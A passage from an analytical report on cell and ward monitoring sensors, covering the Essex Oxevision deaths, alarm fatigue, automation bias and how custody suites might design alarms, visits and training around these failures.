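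Investigators never identified who reset the alarm. Staff had borrowed one another's security passes, and a visitor's pass issued that day also opened the nursing office. Laura Cozens of Oxehealth later told the Lampard Inquiry, a public inquiry into more than 2,000 deaths of mental health patients in Essex, that "display 1" in the system's logs is the fixed monitor in the nurses' office (*Transcript of Hearing 13 October 2025*, 2025). Whoever reset the alarm was therefore probably in the office, with no view of the bathroom.

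### Elise Sebastian

Elise Sebastian, who was 16, tied a ligature in her bedroom at the St Aubyn Centre in Colchester on 17 April 2021 and died two days later. Staff were supposed to keep her constantly in sight while she was in her bedroom. BBC News' *Grave concerns over patient safety system in mental health units* reported in October 2025 that the alarm had been muted and that she was alone for 28 minutes.

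The coroner's report, published four months later, supports neither detail. *Elise Sebastian* (Hayes, 2026) states that Oxevision images showed her entering the bedroom alone at about 6.10 p.m. and that staff found her about 19 minutes later. Witnesses disagreed about whether anyone could turn down or mute the alarm on the office monitor. The inquest established that a doctor had once turned the volume down on the ward, but in an incident unrelated to her death.

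Other failures on the ward are much better documented, and they could easily have left an alarm unanswered even if nobody had touched the volume. Oxevision had been there for only two months, and poor Wi-Fi was stopping it from working properly. Managers told staff to watch the fixed monitor in the office until the problem was solved, but staff did not do so. The person assigned to observations had to carry out about 66 an hour, or one every 55 seconds, which Hayes calls logistically impossible. The observation log placed Elise in the communal area at 6.20, ten minutes after the camera had recorded her going into her room.

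### What the Lampard Inquiry heard about alarms

Oxevision shows an amber tile as a silent warning and a red tile with a recorded voice repeating the word "alert". Each trust chooses what triggers each tile and after how long. In October 2025 these settings applied to a whole ward, so staff couldn't set a shorter bathroom timer for a high-risk patient than for others on the ward. Cozens said a new version, due in 2026, would allow settings for each patient.

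The best figures on alarm numbers are in the Lampard Inquiry's *Transcript of Hearing 14 October 2025* (2025). Counsel took Zephan Trent, an executive director of the Essex trust, through a July 2024 usage report for Ardleigh Ward, an 18-bed acute ward for women. The ward had between 159 and 269 alarms a day, an average of one every five to nine minutes. Depending on the day, staff reset between 59% and 86% of them within 15 seconds.

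Trent suggested that some of these staff may have been near the patient when the alarm sounded, or may have just checked on them. He accepted that others may have reset the alarm before checking, or not checked at all. The device log could help distinguish these cases. A nurse at the bedroom door might properly reset the alarm on a tablet within 15 seconds, but nobody could hear an alarm, walk to a bedroom, check the patient and return to the office monitor in that time. The trust could therefore count quick resets on the office monitor and treat them as suspect unless a visit was recorded moments earlier.

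Cozens explained that "resolved" in the log means only that someone has reset the alarm, not that anyone visited the patient. Staff did not have to log in to reset it, although since early 2025 trusts have been able to require a login.

Trent distinguished between alarms that nobody hears because someone has turned the volume down and alarms that someone hears but resets without going, which is a failure to follow the procedure. He accepted that Elise Sebastian's death had revealed that staff were muting alarms or turning them down. The coroner's later report does not go that far. Asked whether the reason could be alarm fatigue (slower or missing responses after many alarms that did not matter), he called it "one possible analysis" and said he did not know why those staff had acted as they did. The trust accepted that it should have supervised the system more closely from the start, partly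 because of alarm fatigue.

In May 2021, a month after her death, the trust looked into locking the volume at 75%. It could do this on the tablets but found no practical way to do it on the fixed monitors. The jury at the Hart inquest heard that someone at an Oxehealth meeting had suggested gluing the volume buttons.

After that inquest, Essex Partnership University NHS Foundation Trust (2024) told the coroner that the bathroom alarm now repeated every three minutes until the person came out, even if staff reset it each time. It also replaced the term "mute alert" with "reset alert", began retraining all clinical staff and continued its spot checks. Temporary staff now sign for numbered security passes. A new operating procedure followed on 7 May 2025, according to BBC News' *Inquiry 'extremely dissatisfied' with health trust*.

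### Practice at other trusts

The Lampard Inquiry asked other trusts how they used Oxevision, and its *Summary of Oxevision Comparator Trust Evidence* (2026) shows that their answers varied widely. Oxford Health was about to have it in 25 of its 26 mental health wards. East London uses it only in seclusion rooms, where staff isolate very disturbed patients. South London and Maudsley, which reported no problems, stopped using it in 2022 because the rooms concerned closed or moved.

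A safety report on the North East London trust's 2021 pilot listed as an acceptable risk that a patient's location or activity might be dangerous and the user might not act on it. By mid-2025 the trust had installed cameras in bedrooms on many wards, and an internal review recommended removing them from all bedrooms because of safety concerns and insufficient evidence that they achieved their purpose. The trust has kept Oxevision in seclusion rooms and in the suites where police bring people in a mental health crisis. These rooms are the closest NHS equivalent to a police cell, since staff may know little about the person inside.

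The Lampard Inquiry's July 2026 hearings covered the strength of the evidence for Oxevision, and two Oxford statisticians appeared as expert witnesses on the subject (Lampard Inquiry, 2026). The chair planned to return to it in October, and BBC News' *Trust admits 'possible' misuse of monitoring system* reported that her recommendations would not come before 2027.

### How far the ward evidence applies to police cells

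The Essex alarms failed in ways that could all occur in a custody suite. If the software allows it, a sergeant can reset an alarm without leaving the desk. A handset can lose Wi-Fi in a thick-walled corridor, and a shared screen without individual log-ins leaves no record of who pressed the button. An overloaded detention officer can record a visit that never happened.

The alarm rates are much harder to transfer. Ardleigh Ward had one alarm per bed every 1.6 to 2.7 hours, at least 25 times the rate in Rockwall County's jail, where wristbands raised one critical alarm for every 69 hours of wear. The ward's alarms mostly concerned where patients were and for how long, and a police cell normally has a toilet in it rather than a separate bathroom. A police force that set up alarms only for failing breathing would probably receive far fewer.

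The dangers also differ. Both Essex patients died from ligatures, which staff knew were a risk for them, while most emergencies in police cells are medical. A custody officer has had less time to grow tired of one detainee's alarms, but also has less knowledge to judge them by.

### Why people stop answering

Bonafide and colleagues (2017), in *Video Analysis of Factors Associated With Response Time to Physiologic Monitor Alarms in a Children's Hospital*, filmed 38 hospital nurses caring for 100 children over 551 hours. Only 50 of 11,745 alarms required action. The typical response took 10.4 minutes, but nurses responded in about 1.2 minutes to alarms for a potentially fatal heart rhythm. Responses also slowed during the shift, from about 6 minutes in the second hour to 14 in the eighth.

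An earlier study by the same group, *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), examined fatigue more directly. Researchers filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours. Of the alarms about a patient's condition, 99% on the general ward and 87% in intensive care required no action. The more of these no-action alarms a nurse had received in the previous two hours, the longer the next response took.

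Neither study can prove that false alarms caused the delay, because a nurse whose patients set off many alarms may simply be busier. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem by fixing the workload and varying the share of alarms that are real. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) interrupted students with alarms during a demanding computer task. About 90% of the students answered alarms roughly as often as the alarms proved real, which is called probability matching, and the rest tended to answer all of them or none. The idea that false alarms weaken later responses goes back at least to Breznitz's *Cry Wolf* (1984), which described experiments in which people showed less fear of a threatened electric shock after an earlier threat had not been carried out.

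Probability matching is a poor strategy even in the laboratory. Suppose 75% of alarms are real and nothing distinguishes them from the false ones. Someone who answers every alarm is right 75% of the time, while someone who answers a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 for the real alarms answered, plus 0.25 × 0.25 for the false ones ignored).

Ignoring a real alarm from a cell does far more harm than answering a false one. Going is worthwhile whenever the chance that the alarm is real exceeds the burden of the walk divided by the harm of ignoring a real emergency. A three-minute walk is so minor compared with a death that this threshold is well below 1%. In the hypothetical force, where 0.9% of alarms are real, staff should therefore go every time. But they may behave as though the two mistakes were about equally harmful.

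Frequent false alarms don't always lead people to ignore true ones. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, studied collision alerts at American control centres. Nearly half were false, but there was little sign that controllers neglected the true ones as a result. Controllers could see the aircraft on radar and had often noticed the conflict before the alert. A custody officer looking at a blanket on a screen has no such independent check, so the experiments with students may be a better guide to custody.

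Staff are also more likely to ignore alarms because real emergencies are rare. If 100 detention officers shared the hypothetical force's alarms equally, each would answer about five a year and meet a real emergency about once every 22 years. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, found that people who learn the odds from experience give rare outcomes too little weight. Most of these officers would conclude from experience that the alarm is always false, even if they were never overwhelmed by alarms.

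The response rate also changes which sensor setting is best. The table compares the same three settings as before across 10,000 detentions with five emergencies. The response rates are invented.

| Setting | False alarms | Emergencies detected | Alarms staff answer promptly | Emergencies that get a prompt response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive, short wait | 2,000 | 4.9 | 50% | 2.5 |
| Middle | 500 | 4.5 | 80% | 3.6 |
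| Strict, long wait | 50 | 3.0 | 95% | 2.9 |

The most sensitive setting helps the fewest people, even though it detects the most emergencies, because staff respond to a smaller share of its alarms. The settings would rank differently with different response rates, so a force has to measure how often its own staff respond before choosing one.

### Telling fatigue from other causes

"Alarm fatigue" is a convenient explanation after a death because it spreads the blame thinly between the equipment and human nature. The alarm could have gone unanswered because there were too few staff, the system was badly designed or someone didn't care enough to go. Each cause calls for a different remedy and leaves a somewhat different pattern in the records.

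| Cause | What the records would show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | The same person slows as false alarms build up, even on quiet shifts | Slow responses to the first alarm after a long gap |
| Understaffing | Delays grow with the number of occupied cells and constant watches, and routine visits also run late | Quick resets at the desk while colleagues were free |
| Poor design | Failures cluster on one device, message or setting, among new and experienced staff alike | Failures that follow one person from suite to suite |
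| Indifference | One person or team skips ordinary visits as well as alarms, or invents entries | The same people responding promptly once false alarms fall |

To use this table, a force needs to know who received each alarm, who reset it and on which device, when the cell door opened, what staff found, and who else was on shift and what they were doing. Oxevision's log, as Cozens described it, records the device and the time. The rest would have to come from individual log-ins, door sensors or tags, custody records and rotas.

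Judged against the table, the two Essex deaths are only weak evidence of alarm fatigue. Nobody knows who reset Morgan-Rose Hart's alarm, or how many false alarms that person had heard that day. Staff had also stopped making her hourly checks before the alarm sounded, which suggests a wider neglect of observation. In Elise Sebastian's case, the impossible workload and the Wi-Fi failure are enough to explain why staff would miss an alarm. False entries in both records could point to indifference, but staff with 66 observations to make in an hour could also falsify some because they couldn't keep up.

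Ardleigh Ward's figures suggest fatigue more strongly, because its staff received so many alarms and reset most of them so quickly. Confirming this would require showing that individual nurses went to the bedroom less often after a run of false alarms. Short staffing can also contribute to fatigue, because it leaves more alarms waiting, and when those alarms turn out not to matter, staff learn to leave the next one.

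### Fewer and graded alarms

The most direct evidence is for cutting needless alarms, though it comes from hospitals. *Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units* (Whalen and colleagues, 2014) describes a pilot at Boston Medical Center, where heart monitors had been producing many low-level warnings that cleared themselves, so staff had little reason to respond. The hospital removed duplicate alarms, adjusted the limits and moved important heart-rate alarms into the highest category, which required a nurse to act. Audible alarms fell by 89%, from nearly 88,000 a week to about 10,000, with no reported harm to patients.

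It was a before-and-after comparison on one unit, and too small to rule out a rare death that a removed alarm would have prevented. Stricter settings in a custody suite raise the same doubt. Removing alarms that call for no action is safer. A low-battery message can go to a maintenance list, and the system can stay silent about a cell that someone has confirmed is empty.

Grading alarms has its own risk, because people come to treat a lower grade as permission to wait. The amber tile for Morgan-Rose Hart's room was accurate for nearly 50 minutes, but staff seem to have treated it only as an explanation for why they couldn't get a reading. A lower-grade alarm should therefore become a full alarm after a fixed time unless someone visits. Two grades are probably enough for a custody suite, one for emergencies and one for faults.

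### No reset without a recorded visit

The Essex trust has had a written rule since at least 2021 that staff must see the patient before resetting an alarm, but the software let them reset it with one press without doing so. Trent told the inquiry that he did not think the system had a specific box for confirming an in-person check. A box would have helped little, since someone willing to reset an alarm from the office could also tick the box there.

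A tag at the cell door is a stronger control, but an officer can still create a false record by touching it and leaving without opening the hatch. Trent said staff could not falsify records on the trust's observation tablets, because the system marks late entries as retrospective. This exposes someone who fills in six checks at the end of a shift, but not someone who enters "in bedroom" on time without looking.

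A force can find falsely recorded visits by comparing a random sample of entries with corridor CCTV. If one in ten recorded visits is false, checking 20 gives an 88% chance of finding at least one. Regular sampling would give managers a chance to find the problem before anyone dies. The Essex trust reviewed its CCTV about two weeks after Morgan-Rose Hart's death, following a report that staff had not carried out observations properly. Hayes criticised that review as insufficient.

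An alarm that sounds until someone tags the door may also stop an officer from hearing whether a detainee is breathing, or keep a whole corridor awake. Staff may then turn the volume down or unplug the speaker. The system should let staff silence the sound for a minute or two while the alarm stays open on every screen, and let them close the alarm only at the cell. An officer who can't go to the cell must be able to pass the alarm to a colleague without closing it.

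### Repeated alarms and automatic escalation

If the Essex trust's later change had been in place on 6 July 2022, the bathroom alarm would have sounded again at 3.34 p.m. and 15 more times before staff found Morgan-Rose Hart. Somebody would probably have gone to the room in response to at least one of these alarms. The change has an advantage over retraining because it doesn't depend on the first person acting properly.

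It also creates more false alarms. A patient who takes a 20-minute shower sets off six. If all 18 patients on a ward did so once a day, that would be 108 alarms, 90 of them repeats. Ardleigh Ward's figures date from after the change, so repeats may make up many of its 159 to 269 alarms a day. The change was a response to one ignored alarm, but it may have made staff more likely to ignore others. Repeats are less of a problem in a custody suite where alarms are rare. A breathing alarm should sound again if the sensor still detects no breathing after a reset.

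Automatic escalation brings in a second person, but an ordinary escalation timer would probably not have worked in Morgan-Rose Hart's case, because it would have registered the reset as a response. Escalation also passes false alarms on to custody officers. If detention officers in the hypothetical force left one in five of its 500 false alarms unanswered, custody officers would receive an extra 100 a year, and they could grow tired of alarms too. A force should review each escalated alarm to find out why the first person did not respond.

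### Staffing, feedback and training

In the 2017 hospital study, nurses with a single patient responded in about 3.5 minutes, compared with 10.6 minutes for those with more. Part of the difference may reflect how ill the patients were, since a child with their own nurse is usually in greater danger. But it is also consistent with free staff being able to respond sooner, and no alarm design would have made 66 observations an hour possible on Elise Sebastian's ward.

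Extra staff cost money every night. Adding one person only to watch the alarm screen could backfire, because that person would receive every false alarm in the building and might tire of them fastest. They would do more good near the cells, with other duties they can drop at once.

A cheaper measure is for a force to tell staff on every shift and in every suite about each real alarm, so that officers don't judge how likely an alarm is to be real from only five alarms a year. In the same study, nurses responded in about 5.5 minutes if the child had already had an alarm that needed treatment, and in 10.7 minutes if not.

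It is hard to show that training makes staff respond to alarms. The Essex trust began a new training programme in January 2024. The following month, it told the coroner that its incident reports showed staff using Oxevision according to policy and responding to alarms, with no resulting harm. Two years later, Hayes recorded evidence that staff at the trust did not always file incident reports and that some observations were still not taking place. A low number of reports may therefore mean either that staff are responding to alarms or that they are not reporting the ones they ignore.

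## Over-reliance: when staff trust the system's silence

When the system raises no alarm, staff may take that to mean that the detainee is well. If they are wrong, managers may not find out unless somebody dies, because the log has no alarm entry, as it would if staff had ignored one.

### The two errors of automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a system without checking, either by following its output or by taking its silence as proof that all is well. Psychologists divide the resulting mistakes into two kinds. A commission error is acting on a wrong output, often despite better evidence. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no prompt.

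Commission errors usually do little harm in a cell, because officers first respond to an alarm by checking on the detainee. A detention officer who walks to cell 9 after a false alarm will know within a minute or two that the man is only asleep. Harm comes if the officer still believes the alarm after checking and, for example, forcibly removes the clothes of a man who was never trying to hurt himself.

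Omission errors have no such built-in correction. Suppose a man stops breathing, the sensor misses it, and an officer skips a visit because the screen shows nothing unusual. Nothing else will bring anyone to the cell until the next visit is due, and the officer may skip that one for the same reason.

A reliable system can make this error more likely, because staff rarely see it fail. In the hypothetical force with 10,000 detentions and five emergencies a year, a sensor that detects 90% of emergencies misses one every two years on average. If 100 detention officers share the work equally, each would encounter a missed emergency about once in 200 years. With a 99% detection rate, that becomes once in 2,000 years. An officer could therefore work a whole career without seeing a miss, and come to assume that a detainee is safe whenever the system is silent.

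Staff also notice false alarms much more easily than missed events, so they would probably place the most trust in the strict setting from the earlier tables, even though it misses two emergencies in five.

Over-reliance does not always cancel out the benefit of a sensor. The table uses invented figures to show the share of emergencies in which help comes in time. It assumes that punctual visits alone bring timely help in 30% of emergencies, and that visits are as good at finding the emergencies the sensor misses as the ones it detects.

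| Alarm system | All visits kept | Visits half as effective | No visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm for this kind of emergency | 30% | 15% | 0% |
| Alarm brings help in 20% of emergencies | 44% | 32% | 20% |
| Alarm brings help in 70% of emergencies | 79% | 75% | 70% |

A custody suite that stopped its visits would still do better with the best sensor than a suite with visits and no sensor, but it would do worse with the weaker sensor. If the system has no alarm for the emergency in question, every lost visit makes the detainee less safe, and the technology does nothing to offset that.

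### The death of Nicholas Markham

Nicholas (Nicky) Markham died in April 2024 in the care of a mental health service, and the inquest into his death ended in May 2026. According to the law firm Ison Harrison, his family had repeatedly raised concerns about his physical health, including hypothermia, over-sedation and confusion, and felt that staff did not take them seriously enough. His case is therefore closer to the usual danger in police custody than the two ligature deaths in Essex are.

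During his last night, staff used Oxevision in place of face-to-face observations, and nobody checked on him in person for many hours. The inquest heard that the system is meant only to supplement care, and that it raises no alarm if a patient stops breathing or deteriorates medically. Staff were supposed to observe him in person when they could not obtain his vital signs, but they did not do so consistently.

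Staff rarely recorded vital signs that night. They repeatedly noted "movement" without explaining what they had seen. The final entry described him as "asleep" when he was already dead. The coroner found that some staff misunderstood the system's purpose and were unduly reassured by it. Gaps in training and uncertainty about who was responsible also contributed to the failures.

The coroner concluded that Markham died of natural causes and that earlier intervention would not have saved him. He had inhaled material into his airway and become short of oxygen. He also had undiagnosed hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a heart condition that can cause sudden death. A 2022 scan had shown an enlarged heart, but it involved a different trust and the coroner treated it as outside the inquest's scope. The coroner also found that the clinicians treating him could not reasonably have diagnosed the condition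 from what they knew.

The inquest is therefore good evidence that over-reliance happens, but not that it causes deaths. Staff would have been just as slow to find a patient they could still have saved. Ison Harrison points out that the equipment had not malfunctioned.

There seem to have been two separate misunderstandings. The first was to expect Oxevision to react if Markham stopped breathing. It had no alarm for that, so its silence was no evidence about his condition. The second concerned the failed readings, which meant that nobody knew his pulse or breathing rate. The correct response to them was to open the door.

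The notes of "movement" were also weak evidence. In Channel 4 News' *The mental health patients being monitored by controversial camera system*, Priya Singh, a solicitor for bereaved families, said of Oxevision that knowing a patient is moving around is not enough, and that somebody must go in and ask whether they are all right. Rousing does this in police custody, because a detainee has to answer as well as move.

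Campaigners believe over-reliance extends well beyond one ward. They have told the Lampard Inquiry that staff use Oxevision instead of human checks and that this has contributed to deaths, according to LBC's *Use of controversial cameras to monitor mental health patients to be examined*. The inquiry was expected to consider in October whether to make interim recommendations about the system. Laura Cozens, head of patient safety at Oxevision's supplier, has cited 1,774 incidents in which the system helped staff respond to patients who might otherwise have come to serious harm. Her figure is a reason to take the benefits seriously, but it does not include visits that staff skipped or emergencies they missed because they trusted the screen, so both sides could be right.

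### Experiments on monitoring

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes a simple flight simulation in which eighty students watched gauges while doing other tasks. Half of them had a computer aid that told them when something needed attention. On six occasions the aid failed to report an event that was visible on the gauges. Students with the aid responded to 59% of these events, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid wrongly told them to act, they followed it about 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted it and they had learned that the gauges were always right.

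The aid made people worse at noticing the events it missed. The effect may be a different size in custody. The gauges were in plain view, so students without the aid found nearly everything, whereas a custody officer without a sensor cannot see into 14 cells from the desk. The students were also in a simulator, so they had no reason to fear that somebody would die.

Other work had already shown that competing tasks matter. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) asked volunteers to steer and manage fuel in a flight simulation while an automatic system watched the engine. Volunteers caught about 33% of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when it varied from one period to the next. But when watching the engine was their only task, they caught failures very efficiently whether or not the system's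 reliability varied.

A custody officer on a night shift is much more like the volunteers who had several tasks. This suggests that over-reliance will be worst when the suite is busiest, which is also when a supervisor would most like the sensor to take over some of the watching. The experiment also suggests that staff watch more carefully when they have recently seen a system fail, though it doesn't suggest making a sensor deliberately erratic. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-Induced Complacency for Monitoring Highly Reliable Systems*, tested the effect of reliability more directly and found that people monitored a system less well as its reliability and their trust in it rose.

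*On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2007) tested students with an aid that either missed faults or raised false alarms. It found that both kinds of error made students rely less on the aid's silence, and that false alarms also made them respond less well to its alarms. A force that cuts false alarms may therefore get quicker responses, but also staff who check less when no alarm sounds. It should still cut them, but watch whether staff start to miss or delay visits.

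More recent experiments mostly test whether people accept wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnostic advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. Those doctors averaged about 73%, compared with 85% for the others, even though they had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI.

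*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. But these experiments tested how people respond to advice, and a silent sensor gives none. The older monitoring experiments are therefore closer to the problem in a cell, even though none of them involved custody staff.

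### How people perform without a sensor

A fair assessment of staff who over-rely on a sensor must allow for what people miss without one. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, Mackworth (1948) had volunteers watch a clock hand for two hours for an occasional double jump. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and more than 25% in each half hour after that. People also miss more when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that people searching pictures for a target missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did, which is still far more often than emergencies occur in cells.

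The IOPC's custody cases show the same weakness in CCTV monitoring. About half an hour after staff silenced the buzzer of the man who later made a noose, an officer saw him on CCTV "messing with something in his hands". The officer went to the cell, where the man was abusive. The footage appeared to show him sharpening a plastic utensil, which staff did not notice. After the officer left, the man spent a long time using it to dig the elastic out of his waistband, and nobody noted this in the custody record. In another suite, a camera recorded a man taking an item from his buttocks and getting into bed. Staff found him unresponsive about 17 minutes later after a suspected opiate overdose, and a healthcare professional revived him with naloxone.

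Written records can be just as unreliable. The IOPC describes a man who went to hospital and was treated for alcohol withdrawal after staff saw him on CCTV lying on his cell floor. Staff were copying one set of observations into several detainees' records, so after he had left, his record still included an entry that he was sitting on his mattress and that "movement/breathing were seen". The police inspectorate had already criticised the force for this practice. The entry closely resembles the notes of "movement" in Markham's record, although no sensor was involved in this case.

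A death in a Canadian police cell also resembles Markham's, although the failure there was in human supervision. Surrance Myers, 21, died at the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) detachment in Williams Lake, British Columbia, in October 2022. Castanet's *Man who died in RCMP cells inadequately supervised by jail guard* reports the findings of the province's police watchdog. By 2.20 a.m. every officer had left to answer calls, leaving one guard to watch the cells. At 2.57 Myers fell off a bench and landed on his forehead. The guard appears to have seen the fall on CCTV, because she went to look through the cell window before returning to her desk.

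The guard looked again three minutes later, after Myers had stopped moving. She then rang an officer to ask him to release two prisoners, but did not mention Myers. An officer who entered the cell at 4.48 to release him found him unresponsive. The guard said Myers had told her he was "good", but the video did not support her account. The watchdog found that she had not met the required standard of care. The cause of death was never established, so nobody can say whether an earlier response would have saved him.

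Staff can also miss things when they check in person. Henok Gebrsslasie died on a psychiatric intensive care ward in Coventry in August 2021. BBC News' *Lack of ward supervision led to asylum seeker's death* reports that staff should have checked him every 15 minutes but left him unobserved for three hours, and that two healthcare workers falsified paperwork. The jury watched footage from the ward's Oxevision system. According to Doughty Street Chambers, it showed a student nurse speaking to him from the doorway some minutes before his death, while he sat on the floor with a ligature around his neck. She told the inquest that she had not noticed anything wrong. In this case the footage was better evidence than the nurse's observation, but it was only useful after his death.

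Staff can record someone as asleep without relying on a sensor. Leigh Day's *Coroner highlights missed opportunities in care given to 22-year-old William Giles* (2025) reports that, after Giles died on a ward in Dudley in 2023, the coroner found that staff had not completed observations from 5 a.m. and criticised them for recording that he "appears asleep".

These cases weaken the argument for relying on people alone, but they don't show how often people fail, because the IOPC and inquests examine cases where something has already gone wrong. They also suggest that a sensor alone will not correct careless observation. Someone who copies the same line into several records can copy "no alarm" just as easily, and the entry will look more convincing.

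### Whether monitoring excuses thin staffing

Where visits are late because of understaffing, a sensor may look like a cheap solution. The Cook County Sheriff's Office in Chicago wants to install BriefCam, software that analyses camera footage, in its jail. The Coalition to End Money Bond's *Reject BriefCam AI Surveillance in Cook County Jail* (2026) objects that state law requires a personal visual check every 30 minutes and that AI cannot replace it. It cites an audit that found the county out of compliance with cell-check standards nearly 20% of the time. If that means nearly one check in five was missed, each cell missed an average of nearly ten of its 48 daily checks.

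The coalition warns against letting the cameras become a substitute for human oversight, though it does not explicitly say they would excuse thin staffing. It wants the county board to review staffing first and the sheriff to move staff into the jail from other duties. It blames some harm on "cross-watching", in which one officer covers more than one unit and so may be absent when a fight breaks out. Its other safety objection is that false alerts could lead to commission errors, in which officers respond wrongly and cause needless confrontations with detainees.

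The plan does not yet provide evidence on any of this. The Coalition to End Money Bond's *Community Groups Call on Commissioners to Stop AI Surveillance* (2026) reports that the proposal came off a county committee's agenda in May and that 84 organisations have joined the call to reject it. As far as the coalition knows, no jail or prison has ever used BriefCam.

Staffing also matters to the RCMP's plan for AI in its cells. In a call for proposals from Innovative Solutions Canada (2024), a federal programme that funds new technology, the RCMP says its policy does not allow guards into the cell area unless a police officer is present. In most remote and rural detachments there may be no officer in the building, so the RCMP wants a tool that detects dangerous behaviour or symptoms early and alerts the guard.

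The tool would help the guard notice an emergency, but the guard still could not open the cell door. In Williams Lake, the guard already knew that Myers had fallen. With an alarm, she might have called an officer about him at 3 a.m. That would have been a real improvement, but Myers would still have had to wait for the officer to drive back. A second person on shift who could enter the cell would have removed that delay.

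The RCMP also says that the tool should detect and alert with an accuracy of at least 80% to 85%, "including false positives". This requirement is less demanding than it sounds. If accuracy means the share of all detentions that the tool classifies correctly, a tool that never raised an alarm would score 99.95% in the hypothetical force, because 9,995 of its 10,000 detentions are uneventful. If it means the share of emergencies detected, the tool could miss one in five and still meet the 80% minimum. Staff who read only "85% accurate" would not know how far to trust the tool when it raises no alarm.

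Police forces and jails reply that sensors add to their checks. A police officer in Sarnia, Ontario, told ID Tech that his force's system is "just to trigger an additional physical check". The deputy warden for healthcare at Allegheny County's jail told Biometric Update that its wristbands supplement checks rather than replace them. A Corrections1 feature promoting a cell sensor reports that Kentucky's jail standards require physical checks whatever technology a jail installs.

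There is no reason to doubt these officials' sincerity, and a lone guard is better placed with a good sensor than without one. But their statements describe how staff should use the system, and staff may not use it that way. Oxevision was also meant only to supplement care on the night Markham died. Publicity can make that limited role less clear. CTV News' *Barrie police enhance holding cells with new health monitoring sensors* quotes the force in Barrie, Ontario, as calling its sensors "invaluable in providing instant health updates", from which a busy officer could easily conclude that a detainee is fine if no update arrives.

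A force could support its reply by comparing the number of staff on each shift and the share of visits made on time before and after it installs the sensors. If both hold steady, the sensors are probably an addition to human supervision. If either falls, the force has replaced some of that supervision, even if its policy forbids this.

### Checks that do not depend on the screen

The simplest remedy is for staff to make every scheduled visit whatever the system shows, as the College of Policing's guidance already requires. This removes the decision that automation bias distorts, because an officer who has to visit at 3.25 doesn't need to decide whether the lack of an alarm is reassuring. It also limits how long a missed event can go unnoticed. If staff make every half-hourly visit on time, a detainee who has died can't be recorded as asleep for hours.

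A fixed schedule works only if staff keep to it and check the detainee properly. The IOPC's collection includes advice from police custody inspectors that the same staff should carry out a detainee's rousing checks, so that they notice changes. Before looking at the sensor's display, officers could also write down what the detainee said and did. Someone who has just read "breathing normal" may be less likely to notice that a drunk man's answers are getting shorter.

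Adding a second person to watch the display is a less promising safeguard than adding one to make the cell visits. In *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?*, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) found that two-person crews in a flight simulation made as many errors from over-relying on automation as people working alone.

### Warnings when there is no reading

A blank or unchanged display can mean that the detainee is well, that the sensor has failed, or that nobody has asked for a reading. The screen should show clearly which cells the system is not measuring, for example with a grey tile marked "not monitored: visit required" and a running clock. It should never keep showing the last good reading for those cells. In the IOPC case where a previous detainee had obscured the cell camera, such a warning could have prompted staff to clean the camera or move the woman.

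Slight evidence suggests that police users would welcome this. *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement* (Nowack, Alrajeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 12 investigators at a British law enforcement agency about software for analysing criminal material. One wanted the tool to indicate when its output was uncertain. This is one person's preference about a very different task, and a warning can work even if staff dislike it. The RCMP lists alerts for fires, self-harm and medical distress as essential features, but not an alert for a sensor that has stopped measuring.

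Missing readings may be common. In the Oxehealth test that the FDA reviewed, 27% of attempts to measure breathing failed even in good conditions. Suppose staff visit 14 detainees every hour and the system takes one camera reading of each between visits. At that failure rate, about four readings an hour would fail, and visiting each of those detainees for three minutes would take about 12 minutes of staff time.

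Staff can manage that on most shifts, but they may begin to treat missing readings as normal, as they do with false alarms. The warning should therefore become a full alarm if nobody visits, like any lower-grade alarm. If one cell loses its reading night after night, the force should move the sensor or stop describing that cell as monitored.

### Practice with planted failures

Letting staff experience a system failure works better than telling them that the system can fail. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who saw wrong diagnoses during training later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly, but the training did not eliminate over-reliance.

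Practice can also offset the rarity of real emergencies. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) gave people short bursts of practice with common targets and feedback on every answer. This helped them keep searching more effectively when targets became rare again. Airports similarly insert pictures of weapons into the X-ray images that security staff examine.

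The most useful exercise for a custody suite is one in which the alarm never sounds. A colleague playing a detainee lies still under a blanket while the screen shows normal breathing, and the trainer checks whether staff visit on time and insist on a spoken answer. Another exercise could remove the reading and leave the tile grey. The College of Policing's immersive training, which the IOPC compares to a pilot's flight simulator, already puts trainees in a simulated busy suite, so a force could add these failures to it without switching off a real detainee's sensor.

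One such exercise every three months would expose each officer to four missed emergencies a year, instead of one every 200 years. Each exercise should come without warning and among ordinary tasks, because staff who can tell that an exercise has begun may learn to be careful only during exercises.

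## Risk scores in decisions to detain, release or divert

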